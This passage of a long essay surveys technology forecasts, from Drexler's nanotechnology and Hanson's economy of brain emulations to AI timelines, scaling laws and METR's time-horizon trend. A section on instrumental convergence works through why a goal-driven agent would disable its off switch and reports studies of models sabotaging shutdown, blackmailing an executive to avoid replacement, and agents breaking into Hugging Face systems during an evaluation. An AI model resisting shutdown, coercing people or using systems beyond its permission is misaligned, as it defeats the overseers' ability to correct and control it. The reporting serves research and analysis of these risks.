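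All these results come from one company, and they fall far short of a molecular factory. Freitas and Merkle, who signed the 2001 reply to Smalley, are among the co-authors.

| Drexler's claim in 1992 | Reported by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Positioning to about 0.1 nanometres | Better than 0.1 nanometres, near absolute zero |
| Over a million operations a second per device | One operation at a time, with pauses to take images |
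| A one-kilogram object in under three hours | A pattern of 18 carbon atoms |
| Machinery that doubles itself in under three hours | Nothing comparable |

Errors build up quickly over a long sequence of steps. Cowie and colleagues made an eight-carbon structure in four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84%, which give about a 70% chance of completing all four. At 93% a step, the chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake is about one in a thousand. Building Drexler's four-million-atom arm two atoms at a time would take two million steps, so even a 50% chance of a perfect arm would require an error rate of about one in three million. A machine that repaired its mistakes could tolerate a higher error rate. Blue and colleagues report a first attempt at such repair, in which they removed silicon atoms that had come loose and stayed on the surface.

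Their experiments also don't test the room-temperature claim. According to the jitter formula, a part shakes half as much at 77 kelvin as at 300, and about a ninth as much at 4 kelvin.

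## An economy of emulated brains

Robin Hanson, who had complained about Drexler's guesses about society, took the opposite approach. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes a machine that nobody can build, and uses standard economics with some physics and psychology to work out how people would use it. Hanson had told Vinge in 1998 that the future gets gradually harder to predict, rather than becoming impossible to predict past a certain point, and the book tries to predict some of it.

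To make a brain emulation, or "em", technicians would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model with the same connections on a computer. If the model sent the same signals as the brain, it would have that person's memories, skills and habits, and could do that person's job.

Hanson thinks ems might arrive within about a century, but most of the book describes what would follow if ems became cheap while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. He assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to redesign them, beyond a few useful tweaks, so ems will think much as people do. This lets him apply to ems what economists and psychologists have learned about people. He also usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation.

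### Wages near the cost of a computer

Suppose it costs $1 an hour to rent the hardware for one em, and programmers earn $50 an hour. Anyone who copies a good programmer and hires out the copy makes $49 an hour. As more people do this, the copies compete for work and the wage falls. Copying stays profitable until the wage is close to $1. Human wages don't fall like this because a new programmer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a copy arrives fully trained.

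If only one programmer had been scanned, she could refuse to work for low wages. Hanson therefore starts his analysis at the point where a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks exist. By then, he expects nearly all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

Economists call wages at this level Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until most people can barely support themselves. Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's criticisms of the book, objected that Malthus's theory relied on the human drive to reproduce, which ems would lack. But the wage argument only requires that somebody can profit by copying ems, whether or not the ems want to be copied.

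Ordinary people couldn't live on $1 an hour, so they would have to live on their investments. Ems could live on it because they need no food, and a pleasant virtual house costs almost nothing. The inference fails if governments or the owners of the scans limit copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit it, but thinks this would need a lot of surveillance.

### The price of speed

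A computer can run the same em quickly or slowly. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, though nobody has tested this on an emulated brain. He expects this because brains do many things in parallel, so a faster em could spread the work over more hardware. An em running at 1,000 times human speed, which he calls a kilo-em, would cost about 1,000 times as much per hour but about the same per thought.

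An em with $10 in savings could retire by running very slowly. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, running at human speed costs $100 a year and savings earn 1% a year. The em's 10 cents of annual interest would pay for a thousandth of human speed indefinitely, so it would experience about a week every twenty years.

Fast ems would find the world very large. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, and a kilo-em would take a thousandth of that. For two ems to talk naturally, a signal has to travel there and back within one reaction time, so the greatest distance between them is

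distance = speed of light × reaction time / (2 × speed-up)

Kilo-ems, which think 1,000 times faster than humans, could converse without noticeable delay only within about 15 km (300,000 km per second × 0.1 seconds / 2,000). A one-hour flight would feel to them like six weeks. Hanson concludes that ems would crowd into a few dense cities and rarely travel. The distance limit comes from physics and applies to any conversation at that speed, but the crowding also assumes that ems gain from working together, as people in cities do now.

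### Doubling every month

Factories can make more machines but not more workers. Economists often represent this with a formula in which labour earns two-thirds of all income:

output ∝ capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If a country doubles its machines ten times with the same workforce, it has 1,024 times as many machines but only about ten times the output, because there are too few people to use them. If factories could also make workers, ten doublings of both would raise output 1,024 times. (The formula leaves out land and raw materials.)

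Hanson estimates how fast the economy could grow in two ways. He says a machine shop or factory today takes one to three months to make machines equivalent to those it contains. If it could make its own workers too, he reasons, the whole economy might double about that fast. That is optimistic, because a machine shop buys its steel, electricity and computer chips from other firms. Hanson also cites designs from decades ago for systems that would have taken 6 to 12 months to copy themselves almost completely.

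His other estimate comes from history. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias, his blog, Hanson divides the human past into three periods of steady exponential growth, with the growth of animal brains before them. Dividing each doubling time by the next shows how much growth sped up:

| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 30 million years | |
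| Foraging | 250,000 years | 120 times |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |
| Next, if the pattern continues | 22 to 82 days | 67 to 250 times |

Hanson also says that each transition took less time than the world economy took to double in the previous period. If that held again, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to weeks, and the change would take less than 15 years.

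Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, found that each human period multiplied world output by a few hundred, which takes eight or nine doublings. At six weeks per doubling, that would take about a year, so Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two before something else replaces it, though he couldn't say what. In the 1998 paper, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period of growth. The evidence is weak because the pattern has only three steps, one of which is measured in brains rather than output.

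Others think growth sped up gradually rather than in steps. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, which looks more like gradual acceleration than a jump from farming to industry. The shortest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1975, and later ones have taken 20 years or more. Gradual acceleration could still lead to very fast growth, but it has not continued recently, which is a reason not to rely on history alone.

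Hanson's own formal model also gives a slower pace. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* makes deliberately conservative assumptions about computers that can do human jobs. Under these assumptions, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, about 40%. An economy growing that fast doubles in about two years, which is more than ten times slower than doubling every six weeks.

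Perhaps surprisingly, Hanson doesn't think the speed of ems would raise growth much. A kilo-em needs as much hardware as a thousand ems at human speed and does about as much work. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, considered what would happen if the engineers who design computers ran on the computers they designed. If they double the speed of chips every 18 months of their own time, the first doubling takes 18 months on the calendar, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on:

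18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months

After three years the chips would be infinitely fast. That is physically impossible, so the pattern would have to break down before then. Yudkowsky didn't think the scenario was realistic and meant it to illustrate feedback. Hanson replied that it left out factors that even the simplest growth models include. Both are right, but the example shows that Hanson's forecast of steady doubling holds only if research speed isn't what limits growth.

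### Caplan's bottlenecks

In a 2016 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that the real world is full of bottlenecks, such as zoning laws, safety rules and scarce materials, and that an economy that doubled every month would have to overcome them faster and faster. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, even if ems arrived. He accused Hanson of applying growth theory mechanically to a situation it was never designed for, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree. In an earlier Econlib post, he had said that the world economy would never double even within a year.

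In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that a forager could have said the same about farming, and a farmer about industry. Bottlenecks probably delayed both, but people eventually got past them. He expected similar delays before an em economy could start. A city or nation that removed its obstacles might quickly dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong reason to do it.

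A probability of one in a million is far too low for something that resembles two earlier changes in human history. Some of Caplan's bottlenecks would also matter less to ems. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would have 83 years of subjective time in a calendar month to debate a zoning law. But thinking faster doesn't make concrete set faster, and foragers and farmers had many generations to adapt to those earlier changes.

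Growth theory supports Hanson on the direction of change. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theory and conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, but they don't say that output would double every month.

Physics also limits how long monthly doubling could last. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. If energy use grew in step with output, it would match the absorbed sunlight after 12 or 13 doublings. The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now, and because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, it would warm by about 50 °C. Monthly doubling would have to stop after about a year, roughly as long as Hanson expects it to last,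 unless ems moved their industry into space or used energy far more efficiently than we do, as he also expects.

### Testing theories close to home

Hanson defended this way of reasoning in a 2008 Overcoming Bias post, *Test Near, Apply Far*. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted it should test the markets on questions that would be settled soon. MinibearRex (2012) summarises the general advice as avoiding new abstractions that deal only with distant things, and using ones that have worked on near things.

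One commenter replied that a theory that passes a nearby test might describe only a temporary regularity. Gravity stays the same for billions of years and the weather changes daily, so a forecaster also needs evidence that the theory will continue to hold. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers wouldn't have had enough evidence to anticipate it well.

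By this standard, the wage inference is the strongest of the three, because economists have seen how large changes in the supply of labour affect wages. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, for example, the survivors' wages rose in many places. Ems would increase the supply of labour, and the change would be much larger. The growth inference has had no such test, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture workers. The fastest-growing countries have grown by about 10% a year for a few decades, doubling their output about every seven years.

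Even a 1% chance that ems will transform the world is enough to justify writing one book about them. Hanson was much more confident. Alexander quotes him as expecting the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. If the book is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures imply that he gave them about one chance in three.

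### A story and a list

*The Age of Em* has hundreds of details, down to how ems will swear. People tend to find a detailed story more convincing, but every added detail makes it less likely that the whole story is true. If a book makes twenty independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%

If the book makes 20 claims and each has an 80% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct claims is 16. The story they form together is almost certainly false, because it requires all 20 to be correct, but the book is still a good list of individual claims.

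But the claims in a scenario are rarely independent. Suppose all twenty follow from one premise that has an 80% chance of being true, and are all false if it isn't. The expected number of correct claims is still 16, but there is now an 80% chance that all twenty are right and a 20% chance that none are.

Caplan criticized *The Age of Em* in an Econlib post, arguing that everything depends on which people get copied and that no standard academic theory covers that. He said that if employers copied the most docile people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

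Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan picked 23 quotations from them and lowered his estimate of how much was wrong to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of the quotations as misread, impossible to judge or merely about wording. Of the other 19, Caplan accepted 7 and rejected 12, or 63%. Six of the rejections came from his belief that ems would be like robots. Without that belief, he would have rejected 6 of 19, or about 32%.

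So one premise accounted for half the disagreements. The exercise measured only whether Caplan found the claims plausible, and Hanson did the counting. Still, it is a rare attempt to check a scenario claim by claim.

### Who would be copied

Caplan set out his argument in steps, in another Econlib post and in the exchange that followed:

1. Most people, and therefore the law, would not regard ems as human.
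2. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies lived in.
3. Without moral or legal barriers, owners would treat ems however was most profitable.
4. Docile slaves are more profitable than rebellious ones, because owners don't have to spend anything on breaking their will.
5. So owners would copy docile people and keep them as slaves.

Caplan also argued that slavery has often been inefficient because an owner who doesn't know what a slave can do will set quotas badly. If the owner threatens to kill everyone below the 90th percentile, he has to kill 90% of his workforce. With ems, he could test a few dozen copies under extreme threats and demand the same performance from all the others. Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly in fear of their lives.

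Hanson replied that the most productive people alive today are the best evidence about ems, and that threats of pain are not what motivates these people. He had found many studies of productivity, but none in which robot-like or tortured workers did best at modern jobs. According to *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, the literature on slavery didn't support Caplan's view either. Hanson also argued that if ems' wages are already close to the cost of their hardware, an owner gains little by not paying them.

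Hanson has more evidence, but as Caplan pointed out, it comes mostly from workers who can quit. It also concerns typical productive people, whereas an employer choosing among billions could look for someone both brilliant and unusually obedient, and would need to find only one such person.

Alexander reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thought employers would soon use the "tweaks" to give ems the effects of stimulants without the side effects, remove their interest in sex and control their sense of reward. These ems would no longer fall in love or daydream, so most of what psychologists know about people would not apply to them. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that such traits are often useful. Breaks make people more productive, and a wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one misses. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding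 job and still found time to write a 9,000-word review, was the sort of person employers would copy unchanged.

That is a good reason to expect early ems to be fairly human, but they are less certain to stay that way, because employers could try thousands of tweaks on identical copies and keep whatever worked.

Caplan saw a danger to ordinary people if he was wrong and ems did keep human personalities. Suppose each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. About 100 em generations might pass in one calendar year, so the chance that it happens within the year is

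1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth. The calculation is correct if the risk stays the same in every generation. It shows that even a small risk per generation adds up quickly when so many generations fit into a year.

### Whether ems would come first

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's reasoning about a world of ems but doubted that such a world would come about, because he expected AI to arrive first. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take

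20 / 0.10 = 200 years to 20 / 0.05 = 400 years

He had used the same kind of calculation to estimate when Drexler's machines would arrive. Alexander complained that Hanson preferred these conversations to surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years. Hanson's estimate of a century for ems relied on a few enthusiasts, and he cited no similar poll of neuroscientists. Alexander also noted that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings.

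Hanson answered that he claimed more expertise on what would follow from cheap ems than on how likely they were. That is a fair defence of a conditional forecast. But the book also predicted that ems would probably come first, and Alexander's criticisms of that prediction were sound.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejected the premise more bluntly, calling it "a terribly bad prediction" in *Futurists have their heads in the clouds* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2021). He thought futurists go wrong by starting from technologies that don't exist. Mobile phones, personal computers and the internet all existed in 1992, so someone forecasting 2021 needed only to choose the right trends to extend. His own forecast for 2050 included AI systems that a few large companies would control and that would threaten programmers and lawyers before plumbers. So far, that looks much more accurate than Hanson's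 order of events. But Hoel also extrapolated from recent rocket launches to a city on Mars by 2050, so his method doesn't prevent forecasters from choosing the wrong trends. He also objected only to the prediction that ems will arrive and didn't address what would happen if they did.

Brain mapping has advanced since the book came out, but it is still far short of what Hanson's scenario requires. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample.

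Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and nobody has turned it into a program that reliably behaves like the worm. The diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how the connections change as the animal learns. A simple model built from the fly map correctly predicts which neurons respond to some tastes, but it covers only a small part of what a fly does. As of 2026, a working emulation of a mouse is still a distant goal.

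### A forecast whose premise has failed

Meanwhile, AI programs write software, prove theorems and hold long conversations. Hanson's scenario requires AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. That now looks very unlikely, although there is no agreed way to measure the halfway point.

This doesn't refute his conditional claims, such as the claim that ems would crowd into cities, because nobody can test them unless ems exist. It does make them less likely to be useful. If they have a 30% chance of being useful when the premise holds, and the chance of the premise falls from one in three to one in thirty, the overall chance falls from 10% to 1%.

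However, some of the inferences don't require emulated brains. An employer won't pay a person much more than it costs to run a program that does the job equally well, whether or not the program began as a scan. The growth argument requires workers that factories can make, and AI programs with robots would meet that requirement if they could do every job. A program can also run faster on more hardware if its work can be split up. These inferences can hold even if the premise is false, though they still depend on how capable and how cheap the programs become.

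The chapters on love, religion, family-like clans and retirement don't carry over, because they depend on workers being copies of people. If ems arrive later, even the wage forecast will need to change. An em would compete with software that had already pushed wages down, and if that software did the same work on less hardware, the going wage wouldn't cover the cost of running the em.

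## Artificial intelligence, foreseen in outline and misjudged in timing

Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, and was probably wrong about the order. Others have forecast AI directly since the early days of computing, and many gave dates that anyone can check. A few tried to work out from theory how an intelligent machine would behave whatever its purpose. More recently, researchers have measured how AI systems improve as they grow and extrapolated those trends.

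### The machine Good described

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. He had earlier guessed 1978, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), and was wrong both times.

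Good described the machine much more accurately than he dated it. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once, that would be good at ordinary language and would learn partly from reward and punishment, somewhat as a child does. Today's leading systems are very large neural networks running on highly parallel chips. Companies train them on text and then partly by reinforcement. Good also thought people would be able to program computers by typing ordinary language if and only if machines could translate almost perfectly, because both depend on meaning. Those two abilities arrived within a few years of each other.

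He got some details wrong, such as his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. He also said that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, people might have to settle for machines with an immense memory that would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, mostly without inspiration. That is a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, but Good thought such a ceiling was unlikely.

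Good got the outline right because he reasoned from the brain, the one intelligent device that already existed. He could infer from it that a network of slow and unreliable parts can be intelligent if there are enough of them, but not how long people would take to build one. He supposed that simulating every neuron, at ten dollars each, might cost $100 billion, but he doubted that anyone would invest much before seeing such a machine work.

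### Dates read from hardware

Later forecasters replaced Good's guess with a calculation. They estimated how much computing the brain does and extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that level.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Such intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and the rest of the forecast is open until the end of 2030. Vinge also wrote that he might be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most people thought, in which case the computers of 1993 could be ten billion times too weak. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of more complicated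 chips, but it kept improving.

The roboticist Hans Moravec showed his working in most detail. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each one:

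retina = 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The estimate is consistent with the match if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec called that fraction plausible, but nobody had measured it, so the check is weak.

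He concluded that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s, which was roughly right. A graphics card costing one or two thousand dollars can now do nearly 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, although these aren't quite the same as the instructions he counted.

Moravec hadn't always given that date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of Apollo could supply the computing in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying twenty. His estimate of the computing needed to match the brain also rose, from 10^12 operations a second to 10^13 and then 10^14. This increase had a limited effect on the date because he had found that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a hundredfold error about the brain moves the date by only ten years. Dates read from a steep trend are therefore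 not very sensitive to errors in the estimated requirement.

Moravec was wrong about who would pay for AI. He thought nobody would waste a twenty-million-dollar computer on imitating one human when millions of inexpensive humans were available, so AI would have to wait until a machine brain cost about $1,000. Companies have instead spent billions on computers to train AI systems, because a huge number of customers can use copies of a trained system. Moravec did foresee the copying, since he expected large computers at the factory to do the learning and robots to receive copies of the result.

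The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in his 2005 book that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In an appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023.

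Kurzweil's own chart shows that the hardware fell short. He told Science Friday that its latest point was 135 billion calculations a second, and the chart is in constant dollars, so $1,000 bought

1,000 × 135 billion = 1.35 × 10^14

calculations a second, or about 74 times less than he had forecast. He had expected progress to accelerate. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that the time for computing per dollar to double had shrunk from three years before 1950 to two years, and then to one. He now calls the chart "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means that the doubling time has stayed the same.

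Whether computers have passed the Turing test depends on how hard the test is. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet about the test with the software developer Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews. He has kept his 2029 date, but according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI* he now defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching an expert in every field at once. No human can do that, and a machine could pass a Turing test without doing it.

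Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, forecast human-level AI for about 2025 to 2028. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that he was 90% confident it would come between 2018 and 2036. He also expected computers capable of 10^18 calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020. The first entered the standard supercomputer ranking in 2022, and they are still rare. Even so, Legg has hardly changed his AI forecast. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* (The Decoder) reports that he sees a 50% chance of an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do by 2028. He expects an AI that can also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

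| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good, 1962: machines that design better machines, in 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap hardware to match a brain in the 2020s | Roughly held |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 in about 2023 | Missed by a factor of about 74 |
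| Kurzweil, 2005: a computer passes the Turing test by the end of the 2020s | Met in a short test, open in a long one |
| Legg, 2009: human-level AI in about 2025 to 2028 | Open |

The later forecasters did better than Good, but they are also the ones people remember, partly because AI has improved quickly as their dates approached. They could extend a hardware trend, but none of them could say what program would use the hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and it is the kind of discovery that Popper thought nobody could predict.

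### Different goals, similar means

Nobody knows what a future superintelligence would want, which was the difficulty with Bostrom's list of possible values. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that something about its behaviour could still be predicted, because agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same means. Bostrom developed the argument in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Both papers included continued existence, resources, greater abilities, and protection of the agent's present goals from change among these means.

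A small calculation shows why continued operation is on the list. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its only task if it stays on, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is then 72%. If it disabled the switch, the time this took would lower the 90% to 85%, which is still higher than 72%.

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

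disable the switch: 85%

An agent that cares only about its task will disable its off switch, because staying on makes it more likely to complete the task. This is true whether the task is curing a disease or counting grains of sand, so a forecaster can predict it without knowing the task. Money, computing power and information also raise the chance of completing most tasks.

The result depends on what the agent ignores. If its goal includes obeying the person at the switch, disabling the switch counts as a failure. The agent would also leave the switch alone if disabling it lowered the chance of success by more than 18 percentage points. An agent with a brief task may not need more money or a longer life. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in certain simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open. But the goals that companies train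 into AI systems are not a random sample of possible goals, and the systems don't always find the best strategy.

This forecast applies only to agents that plan well and care about little except a goal, and it doesn't cover when they will exist. Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom and Yudkowsky combined it with two other claims to argue that AI could destroy humanity: that a machine could have almost any goal, however intelligent it was, and that its abilities would grow extremely fast. Convergent means alone would make a machine troublesome but not powerful.

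### Shutdown tests and a break-in

Until recently no AI agent was capable enough to test the forecast on. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow itself to be shut down, and did so far more often without that instruction.

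Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused, because they had been instructed both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When the two researchers added an instruction that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. This is evidence against a general drive to survive, but it counts less strongly against Omohundro's argument, in which an agent protects itself only because it has something to finish. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite clear instructions not to.

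Also in 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional company's email. When the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, the model often tried to blackmail him. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested.

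In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an investigation published that August, METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits the broad version of the forecast, because knowing how the scorer works helps with almost any task that has a score, and the agents used someone else's computers to find out. The incident is not evidence that the agents wanted to survive or to gather resources for their own sake.

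All of this evidence has a rival explanation. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and their training rewards them for high scores. A model could resist shutdown because it is imitating a story or repeating a rewarded habit, without working out that staying on would help. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the goal, or how much staying on helps to achieve it, and see whether the behaviour changes. The instruction about priorities was one such change, and the behaviour changed in that experiment.

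### Scaling laws

Trend extrapolation has given AI researchers their most exact forecasts. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this. If the model gave the correct next piece a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the average loss falls smoothly as people use more computing to train the model:

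loss ∝ computing^(−0.05)

With ten times as much computing, the loss falls to 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, of its previous value. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 14%, and an 11% lower loss raises this to about 17%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. This pattern is very reliable, and companies have found the improvements worth paying for even though they are small relative to the extra computing.

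As with solar panels, nobody derived the rate from an accepted theory, and later work revised the formula. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that Kaplan's team had recommended models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. Their own version was

loss = floor + *A* / (model size)^0.34 + *B* / (amount of text)^0.28

where *A* and *B* are constants and the floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. If the supply of good text runs out, the last term stops shrinking however large the model becomes.

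The method works when used carefully. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. Since 2024, however, much of the progress has come from further training with reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each problem, neither of which is described by the formulas above.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

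Most people want to know whether a model can do arithmetic, write a program or help someone build a weapon, and these abilities were harder to predict than its loss. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this contrast in 2022 in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. One of their examples was three-digit addition by versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. The loss fell smoothly over the same range.

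Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the answer has four digits, and the model gets each one right with an independent probability *p*, then

chance of a correct answer = *p*^4

When *p* is 30%, the model is right about 0.8% of the time. This rises to 8% when *p* is 53%, and to 81% when *p* is 95%. These values of *p* are invented, but they show how steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, many of the leaps in their data became gradual improvements.

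This method helps a forecaster who already knows which ability to measure and has smaller models to measure it on. OpenAI used it to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth as much computation. But users often need the whole answer to be right, so for them the leap in ability is real. The method also doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues were concerned about this too, because people keep finding new uses for a model after its release.

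### How recent forecasts scored

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI's progress in the 2020s. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on other questions, how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

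*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred the other way. It describes, often month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research and become superhuman by about the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its early predictions and found that progress had been slower than forecast. Such an error grows with the horizon. At two-thirds of the forecast pace, something forecast for three years ahead would take four and a half. Even so, being wrong mainly about speed in its first year is a respectable result for a scenario that most readers found absurd.

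METR's "time horizon" is probably the most widely quoted trend. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away:

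7.4 × 7 months ≈ 52 months, or the middle of 2029

In January 2026 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, the 7.4 doublings needed to reach a month of work would take 22 months, ending around the end of 2026.

METR can't check this, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It has too few long tasks, and paying skilled people to spend weeks on one to time it is expensive. In March 2026 it also corrected an assumption in its analysis, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That is one month of progress at the faster pace. A more serious limit is that most of the tasks have clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, whereas much real work has neither. Employers also usually need a worker who succeeds more than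 half the time.

### Thorstad's objection

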